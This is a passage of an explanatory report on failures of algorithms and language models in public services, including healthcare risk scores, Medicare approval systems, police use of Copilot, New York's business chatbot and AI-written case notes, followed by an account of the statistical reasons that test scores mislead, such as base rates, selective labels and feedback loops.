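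The researchers also worked with the algorithm's maker, which confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm to score patients on a combination of predicted health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is firm evidence that healthier white patients got places in the programme ahead of sicker Black patients. Doctors could have corrected the ranking when they chose among the referred patients, but they undid only a small part of the bias. The study did not measure how losing a place affected patients' health, which depends on how much the programme helped those who got in.

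### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Some disabled and elderly people in Arkansas lost care at home after the state began using an algorithm to set their hours, and they could describe exactly what they had lost. The state pays for this care through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of help they needed. Under the new system, a nurse still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but a computer used some of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

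Nearly half of the recipients lost hours of care, though many others gained some. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and cannot use her hands properly, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse could not explain the result to her or change it. State officials argued that the algorithm was fairer because nurses had given similar people different amounts of care.

The rules could produce bad results even if the computer followed them correctly. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that one question was about foot problems, and that an assessor had recorded none for a person whose foot had been amputated. The answer was true in a sense, but it made the person seem to need less help.

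The state's version also contained coding errors, which were discovered only because recipients sued. A software company had installed a version that ignored problems with diabetes. The code also mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few. Dobbs may have been one of them. Many more people lost hours because the algorithm worked as the state intended, so correcting the code would have left most of the cuts in place.

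Recipients described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and missing treatment because no carer was there. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, finding that they faced irreparable harm. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it. He did not decide whether the algorithm gave people the right number of hours. Nobody has measured the effect of the cuts on recipients' health across the state, but the link between the algorithm and the harm is much more direct here than in the hospital cases, because the algorithm's output set the hours of care and people went without help in the hours it cut.

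### nH Predict

Two lawsuits allege that an algorithm called nH Predict cut short the care of elderly patients in a similar way. The algorithm affects people in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that the government pays private insurers to provide. Many of these patients need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need care by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

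The main case is against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, whose subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, summarises the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026). The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, say UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm. The family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company let the algorithm override doctors, knowing that few patients would appeal.

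UnitedHealth denies this. It says that nH Predict is a guide to help staff and families plan a patient's care, and that the company decides what to cover under Medicare's rules. Internal documents that the news site STAT obtained in 2023 suggest that the guide had a lot of influence. NaviHealth had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who missed it risked discipline. Even an accurate prediction makes a poor limit, because if similar patients needed 19 days on average, many of them needed longer.

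The 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials might have been right or wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. A high reversal rate is also normal in Medicare Advantage. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Potter reports that patients appealed only about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. The low appeal rate is troubling too, because most people who were wrongly refused would never find out.

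In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, which said that clinical staff would make these decisions. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents about the algorithm. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Since the remaining claims concern what the company promised, the case could end without a finding on how accurate the predictions were. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

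### WISeR

In January 2026 the US government began testing AI-assisted approval in traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed permission before treating someone. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers 13 kinds of treatment in six states, including steroid injections for back pain. Officials chose treatments they consider prone to fraud or overuse. They had some reason for suspicion, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, a treatment for wounds, had risen nearly 700% in two years (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The pilot excludes emergency treatment and any treatment that would be dangerous to delay, according to *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*.

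A doctor's office uploads a patient's records to a website run by one of six private companies. The company's software quickly approves requests that meet Medicare's criteria, and a clinician must review any request before the company refuses it. The company gets a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives it a reason to refuse requests. It loses the payment if the patient wins an appeal. Low scores for quality also reduce its pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the government.

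The first study of the results, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, compared the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Officials had planned to include some further treatments in the pilot but left them out, and use of these did not fall, so the pilot probably caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, perhaps because doctors had learned what the companies wanted to see.

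Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The study also could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring doctors to ask permission, because the pilot introduced both at once. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told officials a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. If it did, any early drop in care there came from the paperwork, or from doctors deciding not to ask.

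The evidence of delay is better. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but the records EFF obtained include a request that had waited 83 days. In Washington state, 16 hospitals reported that approval now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The University of Washington's hospitals had nearly 100 patients waiting for back injections, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. The state's hospital association opposes the programme, but government letters to the companies describe similar problems. On 6 February officials told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

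Many of these delays came from ordinary technical faults that even a perfect model would not have prevented. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Innovaccer's website did not work properly for weeks, and that some doctors in Arizona had approval but could not get paid because a tracking number arrived late.

Doctors suspect that AI has caused some of the wrong refusals too. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told Tahir that the company had refused a patient spinal surgery because of numbness, even though he had recorded four times that the patient had none. The head of the company responsible for Oklahoma said he had not heard of any such AI errors. A hurried human reviewer could also have misread the notes, and the companies have published too little about their software for outsiders to tell whether AI was at fault.

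Refusals are common. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt and 84% after a doctor had reviewed them, compared with more than 92% in Medicare Advantage. The refusals may have been correct, since officials picked these treatments because they believed doctors were overusing them.

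The evidence of injury comes mainly from doctors and patients. Staff in Ohio described patients crying in pain while waiting for approval. A New Jersey doctor told Tahir that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive treatment before approval arrived. Weeks of avoidable pain are an injury even if the treatment eventually comes, but nobody has counted how many people went through this. Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the government's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal, and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

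## What has gone wrong with language models in public bodies?

Language models write text, unlike face matching and risk scoring, which give staff a name or a number. Public bodies now use language models to answer questions, take meeting notes and do research for reports. Developers train the models on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, then train them further to give useful answers. A false sentence can be as likely to come next as a true one, and it reads just as smoothly.

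The travel match in the British child benefit scheme could make only two kinds of error, flagging a case wrongly or missing one. A language model summarising a case file can invent a fact, leave one out, attribute it to the wrong person or describe it in loaded words. Two good summaries of the same file may not share any sentences, so testers have no fixed list of right answers to check them against.

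An agency also has to buy or build a risk score, which gives someone a chance to ask for a test. But an employee with access to a general chatbot can use it for a new task by typing a request, and managers may never find out.

### Police and Copilot

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv without visiting supporters. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, had decided on 16 October to exclude them. It acted mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police, who pointed to disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

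After a public outcry, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. The police told it in a written report that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham. That match never happened, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a member of the force told police inspectors the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

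The invented match cannot have caused the ban, which was already eight days old. But the police had also written to the group's chair on 10 October, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that some of the questionable claims in that letter also came from an AI search. The letter described organised violence against Muslim communities and people being thrown into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that only one person was thrown into the water, and that this person was a Maccabi supporter.

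Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces, found that officers did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October. He thought commanders would still have had the errors in mind when they recommended the ban. The force had begun to turn against admitting the fans after a call with Dutch police on 1 October, so the AI errors probably strengthened a case that officers were already making.

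Some of the errors had nothing to do with AI. The report claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police had deployed 1,200, and remembered mentioning 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, and found that some of the material had never gone through the force's intelligence unit. Checking the West Ham match would have taken a minute.

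The truth took much longer to come out. The Sunday Times exposed errors about Amsterdam in November by asking the Dutch police. On 1 December, MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the match, and he attributed it to "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about the use of AI, although others in the force knew by then. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports that he stepped down that month.

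The force had been considering using AI but had not yet authorised it, according to a parliamentary debate in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*. The police watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It was examining an allegation that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

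Staff may break the rules for using a language model even when their employer has approved it. Derbyshire police approved Copilot in May 2025 for jobs such as drafting reports and summarising information, and told officers not to enter sensitive or personal data. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes allegations that a senior detective used Copilot to assess risk, make policy decisions and justify decisions in criminal investigations. After an internal review, the force referred the case to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) in June 2026. If the allegations are true, Copilot's output influenced decisions about real suspects or victims, but the IOPC has made no finding and nobody has publicly identified a wrong decision. Earlier that month, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake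 Evidence* (2026) reported an allegation of AI-made evidence in the same force. It is unclear whether both reports concern the same officer.

Sometimes staff do catch the error. In Utah, software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. TechSpot reports that a human noticed the mistake before anyone filed the report, though a wrong name or time would have been easier to miss.

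### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched MyCity, its chatbot for business owners, in autumn 2023. In 2024 journalists from The Markup and THE CITY asked it about laws they had already looked up. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which was illegal.

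The city left the chatbot online and told users not to treat its answers as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024), an odd warning for a service meant to explain the law. In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to answer questions about government services in general.

The city's technology office maintained that more than 95% of the answers were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputes this figure. The office had based it on the prompts it had recorded, not on all the questions people asked. When the auditors included all the questions, they found that between 84.8% and 92.7% of answers were accurate in August 2025. People asked about 1,100 questions a month that summer, so roughly 80 to 170 a month may not have got an accurate answer.

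The auditors and the office also disagreed about what users thought. Only 70 people rated an answer in July and August, and 50 of them disliked it. The auditors calculated that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office divided the 50 by the total number of questions and got about 2%. Neither figure is much use, because unhappy people are probably more likely to rate an answer, and those who didn't rate one weren't necessarily satisfied.

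The auditors' own checks are more informative. When they asked about rubbish disposal for businesses, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but when they asked again in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" in lowercase could also change the response. Testing each question only once would therefore have missed some failures.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. Nobody has identified a worker or tenant who was harmed by its advice. But a waiter whose employer kept some of the tips would have had no way of knowing whether the employer was following the chatbot's advice.

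### Notes of conversations

Errors in case notes bear more directly on decisions about individuals. Many social workers now record their conversations with people in care and let an AI tool write the notes. The Christian charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use such tools and that 98% of GPs have access to one. Its figures draw on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. In 2025 the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to the social care law advice service CASCAIDr (2026).

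The most serious error described in CARE's account of the research is that some official records wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. A later reader would assume the person had talked about suicide, and a council might step in unnecessarily or stop trusting what the person told it. It isn't known whether any of these warnings changed a decision, and interviews with 39 people can't show how often such errors occur.

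The institute's Imogen Parker argues in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that AI transcription tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people they look after, provided that someone reviews the notes properly. But the institute found that councils' evaluation of the tools was "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

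The best-known measurement in health care dates from 2023, when Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text and underlies some medical note-taking products. In about 1% of audio clips, it added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken, and nearly 40% of these additions were potentially harmful, such as invented violence. The clips came from research interviews, not consultations, and today's tools may do better. The University of Oxford plans to compare notes written by GPs with notes written by AI for the same consultations. It says there is limited evidence on how AI note-taking tools affect the quality of care, even though nearly every GP in the country can already use one.

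### Deloitte's references

A public body can also receive AI errors from a contractor. In 2025 the Australian government published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a non-existent book by one of his colleagues. He found about 20 errors in all, including citations of academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a judge in the court case that ended Robodebt.

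The Australian Financial Review reported his findings that August. In October the government published a corrected version of the report, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte returned the last instalment of its fee, which totalled about A$440,000. It did not say that AI had caused the errors, but invented references are a typical mistake of such models. The following month The Independent, a Canadian news site, found false references in a Deloitte report on health staffing for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

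The Australian department said that the corrections did not change the review's recommendations, and no jobseeker is known to have lost money because of the errors. But the review was supposed to check whether an automated penalty system followed the law, and officials accepted it without noticing that some of the legal authority it cited did not exist.

### Can anyone test a general-purpose model?

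Better checking would have caught many of these errors, but Relins and Birks, policing researchers at the University of Leeds, see a more basic problem. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (July 2026), they argue that public bodies rely on safety checks that only ever worked for single-purpose models, such as face matchers and risk scores.

Accuracy is harder to measure for a language model than for a single-purpose model, whose developers decide in advance what counts as a right answer and can therefore count the wrong ones. An analysis written by a language model may contain no false statements and still mislead, because it leaves out one fact or gives too much weight to another. People may also disagree about what a good analysis would look like.

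Testers can check a risk score for bias by comparing its error rates for different groups. In free text, bias may lie in word choice. For instance, a model might describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another who behave the same way as "distressed". Relins and Birks cite experiments by Bai and colleagues in which models passed standard bias tests but still associated race with crime when tested indirectly.

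An analyst can explain a risk score by changing one input at a time and seeing how the score changes. A language model will readily give reasons for its conclusion, but experiments have shown that those reasons are often not what produced it. An officer who reads them may feel reassured without having learned anything about how the model works.

The remaining problem is accountability. Someone who receives a risk score can add what they know about the case before deciding, but a language model does the officer's work of reading and weighing the evidence. Relins and Birks argue that the officer can only check the model's analysis by redoing it, in which case the model has saved no time.

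Relins and Birks also think something is lost because general models are so easy to use. Building a single-purpose model takes labelled data, money and specialists, and developers have to define the task and measure the model's errors. An agency can skip all of that with a general model. They want police to pause operational use until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks and published the results, and they want an independent regulator with the power to refuse such use.

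One reply is that an agency can test a general model on the one job it wants the model to do. Relins and Birks answer that a general model keeps its faults however narrow the product around it looks. This is a good reason not to trust a tool merely because it does only one thing, but it doesn't rule out testing the tool on that one thing.

In fact, people have done so. The journalists who examined MyCity needed only a list of questions and the city's laws. Bias in free text can also be measured. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real care notes on 617 older people, made a second copy of each with only the person's gender changed, and had language models summarise both. Across nearly 30,000 pairs of summaries, Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to leave out or play down the same needs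 in women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. Rickman changed one input at a time, the method that Relins and Birks associate with single-purpose models.

Transcription should be even easier to check, since a recording shows what people said. If a council compared 300 randomly chosen notes with their recordings and found no serious errors, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its notes had a serious error. A council that writes 50,000 notes a year could still have up to 500 with serious errors, but it would know roughly how large the risk was.

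A reviewer does not always have to redo the work to find an error. It takes a minute to look up a football match or a reference, and a social worker who was in the room can recognise a sentence that nobody spoke. Omissions are much harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know what should have been there. Rickman's result is worrying because a manager who read only the summary of a woman's notes would have no sign that anything was missing.

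Relins and Birks make a stronger case about what such tests don't cover. A result applies to one version of one model, and suppliers change their models often. LSE notes that it is unclear which models councils use, so a council may not know whether Rickman's findings apply to it. Testing Copilot as a drafting aid would not have shown West Midlands Police how it performs as a source of football intelligence.

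Their comparison is also generous to single-purpose models. They acknowledge that those have failed too, but Amsterdam's Smart Check failed in its pilot even though it had defined outputs, measured error rates and a bias test. The real difference may be that Amsterdam had figures to consult when it decided to stop. A pause would make most sense for police uses where nobody has these figures yet, such as assessing risk or summarising intelligence. It is harder to justify for notes that staff can check against a recording.

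### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

Language models are also improving, which is another reply to Relins and Birks. The best models of late 2026 know much more and reason much better than GPT-4o, the 2024 model Deloitte used, so they should give fewer wrong answers overall. But they still differ enormously from one another in what they do when they don't know something.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models difficult factual questions and looking at the ones they fail to answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm published these results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026):

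| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

These rates are the shares of false answers among the questions a model does not know the answer to, not among all questions. If an official asks 100 questions and the model knows the answer to 80, a rate of 59% means about 12 false answers to the other 20, and a rate of 4% means about one. A model that knows more can therefore give fewer false answers in total, even if it guesses more often when it does not know.

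The newest of the four models guesses the most, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade will make invented facts rarer, though it can choose a model that guesses less. But these questions test general knowledge, so the results are weak evidence of how faithfully a model summarises a document it is given. They also don't measure how often a model plays down a woman's care needs. To find that out, a council would have to repeat something like Rickman's test on the model it uses, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

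## Why does a good score on past cases fail to predict performance in use?

Epic's first sepsis model and Amsterdam's Smart Check both did better in their developers' tests than in use. The people and institutions around a model can cause such a drop, but statistical problems alone can also cause one, even if staff use the model as its developers intended.

### Base rates

A hypothetical fraud model detects 70% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 30% of legitimate ones. Its developers test it on 1,000 past investigations, half of which found fraud. An agency then runs it on 1,000 ordinary claims, of which 7% are fraudulent.

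| | Past investigations | Ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 70% of 500 = 350 | 70% of 70 = 49 |
| Honest claims flagged | 30% of 500 = 150 | 30% of 930 = 279 |
| Precision | 350 of 500 = 70% | 49 of 328 = 15% |

The model is no worse at telling fraud from honesty, but it now has far more honest people to make mistakes about. The general formula is:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

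To keep a precision of 70% on ordinary claims, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 30% to about 2%. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the model classifies 70% of people correctly in both columns. On the ordinary claims, a model that never flagged anyone would be correct 93% of the time.

Smart Check's cases changed in a similar way when it moved from past investigations to ordinary applications. The calculation is correct only if the two error rates stay the same, and they may not. Staff had picked the past cases because they looked suspicious, so the honest people among them may have been unusually hard to recognize as honest. Honest people among ordinary applicants could be easier to recognize, in which case precision would drop less than calculated.

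### Ranking and alerts

In 2019 and 2020, the auditing organisation Eticas examined a model that a Latin American government was using to find children at risk. The audit was not released, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard did not name the country when they first reported its findings in a 2026 paper, so outsiders cannot check the findings. The paper also argues that funders should pay for more such audits.

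The model predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families, which happened to about 3 in 1,000. It scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children who scored highest. Its AUC was 0.94, and it detected 73% of cases at the alert threshold.

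Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated and 5,000 would get an alert. The model would find 219 of the 300 and miss 81. The other 4,781 alerts would be false, so precision would be about 4%. The model could still be a good one, because a child with an alert was about 15 times as likely as the average child to be separated. But a caseworker who was told only the score of 0.94 might wrongly assume that a child without an alert was safe, or that most children with one were in danger.

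AUC compares one true case with one other case, so it means the same thing however many there are of each. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore make a common mistake when they call the AUC of 0.94 "inflated" because separation is so rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) both reject the claim for this reason.

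AUC is a poor guide to action because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC, but surgeons following the model would then deny advanced surgery to women who almost certainly had cancer. Testers therefore also need to check calibration, or whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 4% of children given a 4% risk will turn out to be true cases.

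Even a well-calibrated model may not be worth using if its false alerts do too much harm. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which is the number of true alerts minus the number of false ones, with each false alert weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true one. Suppose the child-protection agency would accept up to 30 false alerts to find one child. The net benefit per 100,000 children is then 219 − 4,781/30, or about 60, so the alerts do more good than harm. If the agency would accept only 10, the net benefit is 219 − 4,781/10, or about −259, and sending no alerts would be better, even though the AUC is still 0.94. The higher tolerance might be reasonable if an alert leads to an offer of help, and the lower one if it leads to an investigation that could break up a family.

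### Proxy targets and missing children

The government described the scores as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the child would be separated from their family. Eticas compared five possible targets and found that the developers had chosen separation because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm they wanted to prevent. Choosing a target this way almost guarantees a good test score.

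Many badly treated children never enter a separation programme. The programme may be full, a judge may decide against it, or the agency may never hear of the child. The model would learn to give such children low scores, and the test would count those scores as correct. The model's 73% detection rate therefore applies only to separations, and its detection rate for abuse and neglect is unknown.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in criminal justice, where models meant to predict crime usually predict arrest. The paper distinguishes targets that nobody can fully observe, such as crime, from those that someone could measure with more resources, such as illness, for which the US hospital algorithm used spending as a proxy. Better records can solve the problem only for the second kind. For crime, testers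 can at least check whether a result holds across several proxies.

The child-welfare developers also excluded children aged 16 or 17, and children with no information about their parents, from both training and testing. The model still scored these children every month, but the AUC of 0.94 doesn't apply to them, and how well it performed on them is unknown. A similar problem may have affected migrant children, many of whom lacked a national identity number and so probably appeared in fewer records. The model rated children with citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, but a foreign child's low score may have meant only that the government knew little about the child.

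The developers deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model, but other children still received high-risk predictions at 0.78 times the rate of indigenous children. A model can pick up such a difference from related facts, and this one gave higher scores to children whose parents had less education or who lived in poorer municipalities. The gap does not prove that the model was wrong more often about indigenous children, since their actual rates of separation may also have differed. But excluding indigenous status made this harder to check. The auditors recommended recording it for testing only.

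### Selective labels

The government at least records whether each child is separated from their family. In many services, officials learn the outcome only for the people they choose to investigate, treat or release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the test data come from the same decision system that the new model is supposed to improve.

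Bail is the standard example. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have turned up for trial. Suppose 1,000 defendants look identical in the data. A judge releases the 600 who seem reliable in person, and 10% of them miss their trial. Of the other 400, 30% would have missed theirs if released. A model trained and tested on the released defendants would predict a risk of 10% and seem exactly right. If the court then relied on the model and released all 1,000, it would see 180 missed trials instead of the expected 100. The test misleads because the judge knew something that was not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this problem.

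Officials can also make the opposite error, wrongly suspecting a group and never seeing data that would correct them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme case, which can be read as an example about loans. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only one type, who make up a tenth of applicants. Each time the lender retrains the model on their repayments, the model predicts more strongly that this type is the safe one, and the lender never finds out that the other nine-tenths would have repaid too. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the mistake and makes it look better supported.

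Fraud investigators have the same problem. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) argue in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* that an insurer that investigates only the highest-scoring claims may never learn the true risks, and they propose making the selection partly random. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does something similar by mixing low-risk requests for benefit advances with high-risk ones.

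### Changes in the population

Developers usually test a model on a random portion of their old cases. Those cases come from the same place and period as the training data, so the test cannot show how the model will perform when conditions change.

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 claimants changed bank accounts last year, and 25 of those 50 were committing fraud. A model that flagged claimants for changing accounts would have looked good, with a precision of 50%. This year a bank closes and 400 honest claimants have to switch. If everything else stays the same, the model is now right about 25 of the 450 people it flags, or 6%. It has become much less useful even though fraud is as common as before.

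Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, failed in a similar way. After some early success, it missed the 2009 pandemic, then predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, notes that many people blame a change to Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who were not ill. The model counted those searches as signs of flu.

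### Feedback loops

A model can also distort the data it will use later. If police record more crime wherever they patrol, a model that uses those records to choose where they patrol next may keep sending them back to the same places.

Lum and Isaac simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California. In 2010, police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. But estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

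That result reflects bias already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The share of crime that the algorithm predicted in the areas it was already targeting then rose steadily.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, and The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not use any of the company's predictions. The researchers had chosen drug crime because they could compare police records with the health survey. They also assumed that people use drugs near home, but HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) points out that the loop would appear even if that were wrong. The loop depends on the assumption that extra patrols lead to more recorded crime.

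Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically how far a feedback loop can skew patrols. They imagined an urn with a coloured ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. A fair split, in proportion to those chances, would give A about 48% of patrols, but in the long run B gets all of them.

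Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. Putting the same crime rates into the paper's formula gives these results:

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |

The danger is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and much smaller for burglary, which victims usually report. The calculation assumes that people in both areas are equally likely to report a crime, which may not be true. Ensign and colleagues also showed that software can remove the loop by giving less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled areas.

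Evidence from outside this simple model is mixed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops both in predictive software and in the older practice of patrolling known hot spots. The software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster, and in some versions it sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. The paper also describes a field trial, published in 2018, that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. The trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time. Runaway loops are well established in theory, but the evidence that they have happened in practice is much weaker.

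### Forecasts that change the outcome

In Oakland, the simulated patrols changed what police recorded but not how many people used drugs. A forecast can also change the outcome itself, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it predicted. A traffic forecast can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the roads where it predicts a jam.

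Hospital warnings are meant to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, which can make a useful model look inaccurate. Suppose a model sorts patients into 100 at high risk, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment, and 100 at low risk, of whom 10 would. Its AUC is 0.70. Staff then treat the high-risk group, and only 10 of them deteriorate. The AUC falls to 0.50, no better than guessing, although the model has helped to protect 30 people. If the developers then retrain it on the new records, it will learn that the warning signs are harmless. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this "performative bias".

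A harmful model can look better after it goes into use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer. To avoid treating people who will not benefit, the hospital starts using a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients it predicts will live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

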